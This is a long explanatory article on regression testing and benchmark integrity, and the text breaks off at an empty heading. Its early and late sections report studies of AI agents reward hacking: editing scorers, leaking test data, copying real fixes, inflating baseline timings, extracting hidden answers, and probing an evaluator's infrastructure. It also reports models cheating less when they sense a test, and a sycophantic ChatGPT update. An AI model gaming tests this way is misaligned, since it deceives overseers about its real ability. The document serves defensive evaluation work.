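At least one published score appears to have been badly inflated. The developers of the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. According to a report that Wang and colleagues cite, the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the real fix from the project's version history. Without those answers the score would be about 61%, although the model might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

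A high score on an exploitable benchmark may be genuine, but it is unverified until someone has examined the runs. This matters most when comparing two versions. NIST points out that loopholes effectively penalise a model that keeps to the intent of the instructions. In a regression check, a baseline that follows the intended rules could lose to a worse candidate that uses the loophole.

### A controlled test of two defences

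Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested how often agents would change a scorer they were able to edit, and which defences would work. Each agent had to improve a small machine-learning model on one of three tasks: predicting credit risk from tables of data, recognising objects in images from CIFAR-10, or judging whether sentences from SST-2 are positive or negative.

Atinafu and Cohen watched for two kinds of cheating: changing the evaluation script, and letting the training script read the test data. For each run, their harness copied the training script, the evaluation script and the data into a new folder. The agent proposed edits, and the harness applied them, trained the model and ran the evaluation. It also logged which files the programs opened, and compared the reported score with one from reference scoring code.

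They tried four sets of rules, which they call trust regimes. One left everything open, two blocked one kind of cheating each, and the last blocked both. The agents ran on TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, or Qwen1.5, with 7 billion, both very small by current standards. The results were the same for both models:

| Regime | Scoring code that counts | Training can read test data | Scripted attack: changed scorer succeeds | Scripted attack: test data leak succeeds | Natural agents: runs compromised |
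|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Agent's copy | Yes | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Scorer locked | Clean outside copy | Yes | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked | Agent's copy | No | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | Clean outside copy | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scripted attacker tried both kinds of cheating in all 120 runs for each model under each regime. Each defence stopped one kind and had no effect on the other, so a team using only one defence would still have had a compromised result in every run.

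A benign control that made no edits produced no false alarms in 960 runs. In 11 of the 240 runs under the open regime, the reported and reference scores differed without any sign of cheating, and Atinafu and Cohen classed these runs as inconclusive. But the control was easy to pass, because the detectors look for changes to the evaluation script and for forbidden file access, and an agent that edits nothing is unlikely to trigger either. The control does not show how the detectors would treat an agent that repaired a genuine bug in the script.

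The natural agents were instructed to improve the score, and their instructions did not mention changing the evaluation or reading test data. Atinafu and Cohen used two such agents, for a total of 240 runs per model under each regime. The agent tried to change the evaluation in half of the runs. In the regimes where it could edit the evaluation script, half of the runs ended with a compromised result, and reported scores were often well above the reference scores. None of the natural agents' training runs accessed the test data.

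Locking the scorer cut the successes to zero. This follows from the design, because the harness ignores the agent's copy of the script and reports the score from a clean copy. The defence also records the script's content hash, which detects that the agent changed the file but does not protect the score. The defence has limits that the experiment did not test. The clean scorer still has to evaluate a model that the agent's code produced, and Atinafu and Cohen list attacks through saved files as future work. Their file log can also miss data that a separate process reads.

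With natural agents, locking the scorer raised the median running time by about 25–31%. With the benign control, both defences together added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen explain that active agents trigger more rounds of evaluation, each with its own trusted checks. Blocking the test data alone added a few per cent.

### Two prompts and an identical 50%

Two models of very different sizes both tried to change the evaluation in 50% of runs, which is odd. The experiment used two natural agents with equal numbers of runs, so the simplest explanation is that one agent edited the script every time and the other never did. Atinafu and Cohen report only the combined rate, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

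Chance is a poor explanation if the figure is exact. Suppose that each run had an independent 50% chance of an attempt. The probability of exactly 120 attempts in 240 runs would be

C(240, 120) / 2²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05

and the probability that both models would hit 120 is about 1 in 380. The authors may have rounded, however. Any rate between 45% and 55% rounds to 0.5, and a result in that range would be unremarkable.

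If the agent's prompt did decide the outcome, the hundreds of runs are closer to two observations, one for each prompt. Adding a third agent could have moved the total to 33% or 67%. The 50% would then be a poor estimate of how often agents tamper with scorers in general, and the match between TinyLlama and Qwen would be weak evidence on whether larger models tamper more or less.

The experiment shows that an agent can compromise its own score without being asked, even when the model behind it is weak, but it doesn't establish a motive. Atinafu and Cohen count any proposed edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, so some attempts may have been clumsy edits by models that understood little of the code. The motive makes no difference to the score. NIST likewise judges cheating in evaluations by whether the result violates the evaluator's intent.

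### Unprompted cases in CAISI's logs

CAISI's examples come from evaluations it had run for other purposes, so nobody had deliberately left a scorer open to tempt the agents. Hamin and Edelman report that cheating produced a successful solution in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, where the agents found answers online. On SWE-bench Verified, the share was at least 0.1% for looking up newer versions of the code and at least 0.2% for gaming the tests. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, it was at least 4.8%.

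CVE-Bench asks an agent to exploit a specific known vulnerability in a server. The scorer checks the server for a specified effect, which in some tasks is that it stops responding. NIST found that several models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Opus 4, caused the effect without using the vulnerability, for instance by overwhelming the server with data. The scorer correctly detected that the server was down, but wrongly counted this as proof that the agent had exploited the vulnerability. Some tasks had loopholes that several models found, which suggests that task design had a large influence on how often this happened.

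The averages also don't show differences between models. All of the test gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from o4-mini, which did it in 5 of 498 tasks, or 1%. Those five instances included the disabled assertion and special code written for the test cases. A team that replaced one of the other four models with o4-mini could have gained one percentage point from test gaming alone, half of a 2-point tolerance.

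Unsuccessful attempts were more common. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini edited the tests in eight tasks, and each of the other four models did so in one or two. OpenAI's o3 also tried and failed to make the tests load a newer, already repaired version of the code. If a harness records only the final score, its owner would not see these attempts and might not learn how much the score depends on restoring the test files.

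### Cheating rates on recent models

CAISI's logs cover models from 2025 and earlier. Figures for newer models vary widely, largely because evaluators count different things.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the evaluation environment or by using a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Its summary gives no percentage, but it does show how much the result depended on how cheating was treated.

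That result is a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, and accepting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of the three estimates reliable. A regression check would need to apply the same rule to the baseline and the candidate, since changing the rule could affect the estimate more than any real difference between the two.

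An earlier METR report covers February and March 2026. According to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. This figure excludes failed runs and shorter tasks, so it is not the cheating rate across all runs.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules that tries to reach the goal by a shortcut. AISI counts attempts whether or not they succeed. A language model read the full record of each run in a set of cybersecurity tests and marked the attempts. Every model tested made at least one. The rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and 7.8%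 for Claude Mythos Preview, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations*. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) gives 475 runs per model, so these rates correspond to about 67 and 37 runs.

AISI regards its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. It also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to its knowledge no cheating has inflated them. In one serious attempt, a setup mistake had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Asking models afterwards is not a dependable check, because they did not consistently admit to their attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time.

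The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. AISI saw no clear trend. NIST cites an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that could be passed only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. Because such tests leave no honest way to succeed, their cheating rates should not be read as rates for ordinary work.

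The newest figures are lower for some developers. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly and includes harmful conduct that doesn't falsify a score. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was using.

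Low cheating rates may partly reflect models recognising that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in environments that deliberately included an opportunity to cheat, as the Reward Hacking Benchmark does. The model cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But in one environment, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt included a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment was quick, and peralice calls the results tentative. METR raised a similar concern in June, writing that a sharp fall in visible misconduct could mean that models had learned to avoid detection.

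Even a fairly low rate of successful cheating could defeat a regression check. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the candidate that really passes 860 needs 20 more passes to avoid the alert. It would get them by cheating successfully on one in seven of the 140 cases it would otherwise fail, or 2% of the whole suite.

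## Baselines that are re-recorded over time

A regression check depends on its baseline as well as its scorer, so a candidate can pass a check it should fail even when its answers are honest and the scorer is sound. Teams regularly replace their baselines, usually for good reasons. But if the new baseline is slightly worse than the old one, the next candidate can pass with a lower score.

### Four kinds of baseline

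| Baseline | Why teams use it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version, kept for months | The standard stays put, so small losses add up to a visible one | The loss of any gains made since |
| Last accepted version | It isolates the effect of the latest change | A run of small losses |
| Rolling average of recent versions | One unusually good or bad run matters less | A slower run of small losses |
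| Re-recorded snapshot | The output changed on purpose, so the old record is obsolete | Any error that the person re-recording it overlooks |

Some speed tests instead measure the baseline again during each run, which can let the code under test affect it.

Suppose that a model has scored 90 for several releases and the tolerance is 1 point. Each of the next ten releases then loses 0.8 points. If the team shipped every release anyway, a check would measure these drops:

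| Release | Score | Drop from last release | Drop from average of last three | Drop from fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 88.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 87.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 82.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 8.0 |

Against the last release, the check never raises an alert, and the model loses 8 points. Against the fixed baseline, the second release raises one. The rolling average also works here, but only because the losses are fairly large. If each release loses d points, an average over the last w releases eventually shows a drop of

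d × (w + 1) / 2

With w = 3 and a tolerance of 1, a score that drops 0.5 points per release never triggers an alert, even though it drops 5 points over ten releases.

By contrast, if the baseline stays fixed while the model improves from 90 to 95, a later candidate can fall to 89 and still pass. Using several baselines catches more regressions. MongoDB, a database company, used to compare each speed test with the previous run, a run from a week earlier and the last stable release. *The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions* (Daly, Brown and colleagues, 2020) explains that the company wanted to catch both sudden and gradual drops.

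### Re-recording snapshots in CI

Jest compares an output with its snapshot exactly, so even a small change in the output fails the test. But one command can re-record every snapshot that no longer matches, and a programmer who meant to change one page may also save an error on another page as part of the new baseline.

On a programmer's own machine, Jest also writes a snapshot automatically if a test has none, and the test passes. If CI did the same, deleting a snapshot would make the next output the reference, whether or not it was correct. According to Jest's documentation, versions 20 and later don't write snapshots in CI unless someone explicitly asks for an update. A test with no snapshot fails instead.

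Programmers therefore re-record snapshots on their own machines and submit the changed files with their code. A reviewer can then compare the old output with the new. This works for a ten-line snapshot but much less well for a thousand-line one, and Jest's documentation recommends keeping snapshots short and reviewing them like code. The rule also assumes that changes to the files go through review, but someone with direct write access to the stored baselines could bypass it.

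### Biocreep in clinical trials

Medical researchers have the same problem with a chain of baselines. When a proven treatment exists, giving patients a placebo is often unethical, so a trial compares the new treatment with the existing one. In a non-inferiority trial, the new treatment passes if the data show that it is worse by no more than a set margin, the equivalent of a tolerance. Doctors may accept a small loss of benefit because the new treatment is safer or easier to take.

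*A victim of its own progress* describes how the losses can build up across trials of migraine drugs. Drug B passes a trial against drug A, and drug C passes a trial against drug B, but nobody compares C with A or with a placebo. Researchers call the resulting decline "biocreep".

How often biocreep happens is less clear. In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated chains of one placebo trial followed by ten non-inferiority trials and found that biocreep was rare. However, they counted only the approval of an ineffective or harmful drug as biocreep, and a software team would care about much smaller losses. Their simulated trials also had two safeguards. A new drug had to keep at least half of the existing drug's estimated benefit, and most of the simulations compared it with the approved drug that had the best estimated effect.

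The exception was when a drug's effect changed between trials. In one simulation, the share of patients whom the drugs could help fell from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. The old drug's recorded benefit then overstated how much it would help patients in the new trial. Using a stored baseline score similarly assumes that the old version would get the same score today. If the team has changed the test cases or the scorer, it can check this only by running the old version again.

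Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, give a less reassuring estimate. They used the margins and sample sizes of 174 real trials to simulate how often each trial would accept a treatment that was actually worse than the old one. In the median trial, 56% of the accepted treatments were worse. This figure depends heavily on their assumption that 69% of all the new treatments were worse. When they assumed 50%, an average of 36% of the accepted treatments were worse. In both cases the trials rejected some of the worse treatments but accepted many others, as a regression check with a generous tolerance would.

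One remedy is to keep a link to the start of the chain. *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original placebo trials. Another remedy is to avoid having a chain. To find out how much doctors can shorten a course of treatment, *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* describes testing all the lengths in one trial, rather than testing a slightly shorter course, adopting it and then testing an even shorter one.

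### Approving updates to medical AI

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) applied the idea of biocreep to AI models in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Until then, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved only "locked" medical models, which do not change after approval, but it was considering letting manufacturers update them under rules agreed in advance. Feng and colleagues simulated several such rules.

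The simulated models classified patients as having a disease or not. Each model was scored on sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detected) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it cleared). An update was acceptable if it lost no more than 5 points on either score and improved at least one.

In the first simulation, each proposed update lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the score that fell alternated between updates. Each update was therefore acceptable compared with the one before, but every two updates lowered both scores by 1.25 points. A rule that compared each update with the last approved version consistently let both scores fall well below their starting values. Rules that required an update to be acceptable against every previously approved version limited the decline.

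The second simulation was more realistic. Proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. This time the fixed baseline performed worst, about as badly as approving everything, presumably because the models had improved so much that even a declining one was acceptable next to the original. Comparing with the last approved version gave the best average performance, because the stricter rules demanded more evidence before each approval. The best baseline therefore depends partly on what developers propose, but comparing with every earlier version avoided the worst result in both simulations.

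The guarantees for the stricter rules assume that the patients and data stay much the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies the harder case where they change over time.

A software team can apply this remedy more easily than a hospital, because it can keep its old releases and rerun them on the current test cases. Storing only the highest score so far is a poor substitute. If ten equally good versions each have a random error of about 1 point, the highest of their scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average. An equally good eleventh version would then fail a check with a 1-point tolerance more often than not.

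### Paired comparison

Random error also affects a single comparison. Suppose the baseline answers 400 of 500 questions correctly and the candidate answers 390, a drop of 2 percentage points. The candidate misses 30 questions that the baseline got right, gets 20 right that the baseline missed, and has the same result as the baseline on the other 450.

If the team compares only the averages, the standard error, a measure of how far the result would typically vary by chance, is

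√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 500) ≈ 2.6 points

But this treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions. A paired comparison instead takes the difference on each question, so the 450 questions with the same result add no noise. With L losses, G gains and n questions, the standard error is

√( [ (L + G)/n − ((L − G)/n)² ] / n ) = √( (0.1 − 0.0004) / 500 ) ≈ 1.4 points

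Without pairing, the team would need more than three times as many questions for the same precision.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired comparison for language models. Repeating each question also helps, because a model's answers may vary. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of about 4 points for a typical comparison, and 1 to 2 points when the evaluator pairs the results and averages over repeated answers. *evalci* (2026) introduces a free Python library that runs paired tests on a table of results for each question. To use it, the team must have kept the baseline's result for each question, not just the average.

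Reported error bars may be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software understates standard errors by 40 to 60%. A standard error reported as 1.4 points would then be between 2.3 and 3.5 points. One common cause is counting related questions as independent. If a test includes the same question in five wordings, the answers tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less information than answers to five separate questions.

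### "No significant drop" does not mean "no drop"

In the example with 500 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the 2-point drop runs from a gain of 0.8 points to a drop of 4.8. If the two versions were equally good, 30 or more of the 50 changed answers would still be losses about one time in ten, so the drop is not statistically significant by the usual standard. But the data are also consistent with a drop of more than 4 points, so they don't show that the candidate is as good as the baseline.

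A team can block the release only if the confidence interval rules out "no drop", but then a small or noisy test helps a bad candidate pass. Alternatively, it can release the candidate only if the interval rules out a drop larger than the tolerance, as non-inferiority trials do. This second rule blocks the release when the result is inconclusive, but it needs more data. With 500 questions, 10% of answers changing and a tolerance of 2 points, a candidate would fail even if its gains and losses balanced exactly, because the interval would still include a 2.8-point drop. That candidate would need about 960 questions to pass.

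The 0.8-point losses in the ten-release example are even harder to detect. At the same rate of changed answers, the team would need about 6,000 questions for one such loss to be statistically significant. The total loss of 8 points would be obvious with 500 questions, which is another reason to compare each release with an old version as well as the previous one.

A flawed test can also make two versions look alike. *Through the looking glass* points out that this has opposite effects in two kinds of trial. If a trial meant to show that a new drug is better cannot tell a good drug from a bad one, the new drug will probably fail. In a non-inferiority trial with the same defect, the new drug may pass. Patients who do not take their assigned treatment cause this problem in practice. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment,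 the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A harness that mistakenly sent a tenth of the candidate's questions to the old model would have a similar effect.

European drug regulators suggest adding a placebo group where it is ethical, to confirm that the trial can detect a difference. A software team can similarly run a deliberately weakened version and confirm that the check raises an alert. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* builds on an earlier method by Kaplan that included such known failures. It also keeps Kaplan's control of comparing two samples from the same model, where the harness should find no real difference. Both methods fix in advance how large a difference still counts as equivalent, so nobody can choose the tolerance after seeing the result.

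### Finding changes in a series of results

A team that keeps its past results can look for changes across the whole series as well as compare two versions. Change-point detection looks for points where the results before and after differ by more than chance would explain. MongoDB adopted this method because the three comparisons it had been using produced far too many false alarms.

The old system raised an alert when performance changed by more than a set threshold, 10% by default. Most of the company's tests varied by less than that between runs, but some varied by up to 20%, so those tests triggered alerts when nothing had changed. A real change of a few per cent in a steady test stayed below the threshold. Over five months, the system opened 2,393 tickets. Staff passed on 160 of them for further work, and 24 proved useful.

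MongoDB replaced it with an algorithm called E-Divisive means. The algorithm tries every point at which the series could be split in two and computes

Q = (mn / (m + n)) × (2B − W₁ − W₂)

where m and n are the numbers of results before and after the split, B is the average difference between a result on one side and a result on the other, and W₁ and W₂ are the average differences within each side. For example, take six runs with speeds of 10, 10, 10, 8, 8 and 8. A split in the middle gives B = 2 with no differences within either side, so Q = 1.5 × 4 = 6. Splitting one run earlier gives only about 2.7. The algorithm takes the split with the largest Q and then shuffles the results many times to see how often a random order gives a value as large. If that is rare, it records a change point and repeats the search on each side.

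In three months of 2019, the new system flagged 178 versions of the code, and more than two-thirds of them were worth following up. Daly and colleagues report that alerts fell from 100 per tracked problem to about 2.25. In an earlier trial, the algorithm had found every regression MongoDB knew about. But nobody had a complete list of the real changes, so MongoDB could not measure how many both systems missed.

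The method is slow to react because a single new result is not enough to show whether performance has changed. MongoDB's version needed at least three results after a change, and alerts typically arrived five or six days after the faulty code. The method therefore cannot be used to decide whether today's candidate is safe to release. For that decision, Daly and colleagues propose checking whether the candidate's result is unusual compared with the latest stable stretch of results.

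### Hunter and a comparison of twelve methods

In *Hunter*, Fleming, Kołaczkowski and colleagues (2023) describe a tool that the database company DataStax built on MongoDB's code. They had found that random shuffling could give different results on the same data. In 100 runs on one of MongoDB's public data series, the algorithm found four change points 43% of the time, three 50% and none 7%. MongoDB had avoided this problem in practice by storing every change point once the algorithm found it.

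Hunter replaces the shuffling with a t-test, which gives the same answer every time. It also examines the series in overlapping sections of fixed size, which helps it detect regressions that are soon fixed. The original algorithm tends to classify these as brief anomalies. In one such case at DataStax, the shuffling version detected both the regression and the fix in only 15 of 30 runs, while Hunter detected both every time. Hunter usually detects a change within one or two days.

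To measure Hunter's accuracy, Fleming and colleagues slowed the network at known moments during a database test. They calculated F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a method misses real changes or reports false ones. Across nine scenarios, Hunter scored between 0.26 and 0.93, while two established algorithms, PELT and DYNP, scored at most 0.25 and 0.44 respectively. Because the true changes were known, this test has an advantage over judging by eye. However, it used readings taken every second within single runs, which may behave differently from the daily results that Hunter normally analyses.

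In a much broader comparison, *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (Costa, Tucci and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve methods on results from Oracle, SAP and MongoDB. Fourteen experts had first marked the apparent changes in 1,500 series.

| | Average F1, default settings | Average F1, ideal settings |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve methods | 0.70 | 0.90 |
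| MongoDB's method | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The figures for ideal settings are an upper limit, because Costa and colleagues used the experts' answers to choose the best settings for each series. The figures for default settings are a better guide to what a new user would get. With those settings, MongoDB's method did well, but binary segmentation, a simpler method, did better. The experts' answers are also uncertain, since at least two experts agreed on 3,286 change points but five agreed on only 618.

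These methods may handle gradual decline poorly. Costa and colleagues suggest that slow trends make changes harder to find, because most of the methods look for level stretches with a jump between them. Hunter can also discard changes of less than about 5%, because developers could not reproduce them, and a single loss of 0.8 points would be well below that. Change-point detection therefore does not replace a comparison with an old version.

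It also cannot compensate for unstable equipment. One team at DataStax received about three alerts a month, all false, because the machines in its data centre varied by around 10%. The false alerts stopped after the team moved the tests to a public cloud service.

### Detectors that learn from recent data

If software calculates a baseline from recent results, someone can also move the baseline by influencing those results. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, showed this for a detector of unusual network traffic that regularly relearned what normal traffic looked like. An attacker who added a little misleading traffic, and slowly increased it over several weeks, could shift what the detector treated as normal until it missed a real attack. Each week differed only slightly from the one before, as in the example of the ten releases.

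Their defence was to use statistics, such as the median, that a minority of unusual data cannot change much. If one result in nine is absurdly low, the mean can drop a long way while the median hardly moves. But the median also moves once most of the recent results have shifted, so a team would still need a fixed reference to notice a slow, steady change.

### Anthropic's bugs of August 2025

Three published accounts describe AI models or products that became worse even though the company had tested them and nobody had tampered with anything. In each case, the main problem was what the tests measured, and a better baseline would not have been enough.

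Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. The first began on August 5, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer inputs. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. In the third, a bug in a compiler, which translates programs for a particular chip, sometimes made the model discard the most likely next word.

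At first, the routing fault affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if all of them had failed, the overall score would have dropped by 0.8 points, too little for most regression checks to detect. An unrelated change on August 29 then sent more traffic to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour the fault affected 16% of requests. Some users fared much worse than average, because once a request went to the wrong server, that user's later requests were likely to go there too.

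Anthropic's checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups. The benchmarks did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It has since developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, added a test for unexpected characters, and committed to running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users. Testing on the live systems is probably the most important of these changes, because a test that bypasses the faulty routing cannot detect the fault.

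### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three changes to Claude Code, its programming tool. In the first, on March 4, Anthropic reduced the model's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits had made the program seem frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, and Anthropic accepted the tradeoff. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

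The second change, on March 26, was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's code reviews, automated tests and internal use all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

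The third change added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of testing showed no regression, and Anthropic released it on April 16 with a new model, Opus 4.7. Users' complaints about the tool then led the company to test individual lines of the instructions with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. The company does not give the number of test cases, but a drop in both models is less likely to be chance than a drop in one.

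Because the three changes affected different users at different times, the overall pattern looked like random variation. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions, and to test the effect of each line. More of its staff will use the public version. It will also trial changes that might reduce intelligence for longer and release them gradually.

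### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy.

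The new model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had no sycophancy score to compare with a baseline. The users' approval was also poor evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic, since people may well like a model that flatters them. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

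OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the measured results look good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates before their general release.

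## Speed tests in which the baseline time can be altered

Running times depend on the machine, its temperature and whatever else it is running, so a time stored last month may not be comparable with one measured today. Many speed tests therefore time the old and new programs in the same session and report their ratio:

speedup = baseline time / candidate time

A speedup of 2 means the candidate takes half as long as the baseline, and a speedup below 1 means it takes longer. Timing both programs together removes the effect of differences between machines. But the baseline then runs in an environment that the candidate's code, or the agent that wrote it, may be able to change.

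### How the ratio can rise when the program is slower

Suppose the old program takes 100 milliseconds and the new one takes 120. The speedup is 0.83, and a check that requires at least 0.98 blocks the release. Errors in either time can change that result:

| What is wrong | Baseline time | Candidate time | Speedup | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 ms | 120 ms | 0.83 | Alert |
| The baseline time is 30 ms too long | 130 ms | 120 ms | 1.08 | No alert |
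| The timer misses a third of the candidate's work | 100 ms | 80 ms | 1.25 | No alert |
| Both of these | 130 ms | 80 ms | 1.63 | No alert |
| The timer misses all but 1 ms of the candidate's work | 100 ms | 1 ms | 100 | No alert |

Errors in a difference between two scores add up, but errors in a ratio multiply. If the harness overstates the baseline time by a factor f and understates the candidate's time by a factor g, then

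reported speedup = true speedup × f × g

In the fourth row, f is 1.3 and g is 1.5. A fixed error matters most for short programs. An extra 30 ms makes a 100 ms baseline 30% longer but a 1 ms baseline 31 times as long. Unlike a pass rate, which cannot exceed 100%, a speedup grows without limit as the measured candidate time approaches zero.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often AI agents take shortcuts when an honest solution is available. It tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each agent could run commands and edit files but had no network access. The four families of tasks were preparing data and training a small model on it, tracing a fault through server logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from scattered files. In the standard setup, the agent's workspace contained scoring scripts and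 other files useful for cheating, an arrangement Thaman considers common in public benchmarks.

An automatic classifier searched the log of each run for exploits, such as editing the scorer, reading files that contained the answers, or inventing the output of a skipped step. In a manual check of 100 runs, 3 of the 50 flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the 50 unflagged runs contained an exploit. The exploit rate counts every run that contained an exploit, whether or not the agent gained from it.

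Rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's base model but had different later training, had a rate of only 0.6%. Among the task families, performance optimisation had the highest average, narrowly ahead of log forensics:

| Task family | Average of 13 models | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance optimisation | 5.4% | 14.5% | 15.8% |
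| Log forensics | 5.1% | 13.2% | 14.0% |
| Multi-file reconstruction | 4.0% | 10.2% | 13.5% |
| Data pipeline | 3.1% | 7.5% | 12.1% |

The smallest underlying figures are doubtful. Thaman ran ten instances of each six-step family per model, plus 35 chains of linked steps, so a single exploit should be at least 1% of a model's runs in a family, but some published family rates are as low as 0.3%. The large gaps between models are better evidence than differences of a fraction of a percent.

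In one of Thaman's examples, an agent had to make a matrix multiplication program four times as fast. It changed the program only superficially, then edited the benchmark script to time fewer repetitions and add a fixed amount to the baseline time. The script reported a 5.1-fold speedup. Thaman attributes a factor of 4.7 to the benchmark changes, which leaves a real speedup of about 1.09-fold (5.1 / 4.7). Timing fewer repetitions makes a measurement less reliable but not consistently faster, so the longer baseline probably accounts for most of the 4.7.

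Thaman calls these examples synthetic reconstructions of recurring patterns, so the numbers illustrate the failure and do not come from one particular run. The benchmark's own speed tasks are scored only on times that the grader measures, not on times that an agent reports.

Thaman also tested four defences: moving the scorer out of the agent's reach and making it reject malformed output, removing files the task did not need, checking that the agent had carried out each step, and varying intermediate values between runs. Together they cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Protecting the scorer was the most effective single defence, but alone it reduced the exploit rate only to 3.8%. These figures are averages across all the task families, and Thaman gives no separate result for speed tests.

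All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their exploit rates are a poor guide to those of current models. When Thaman made the honest solutions more laborious but left the opportunities to cheat unchanged, every model's rate rose. R1-Zero went from 13.9% to 22.3%, o3 from 11.8% to 19.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0% to 1.8%, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 0% to 1.2%. Neither Claude increase is statistically significant on its own, but an increase in all 13 models is unlikely to be chance.

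### False speedups in GPU kernels

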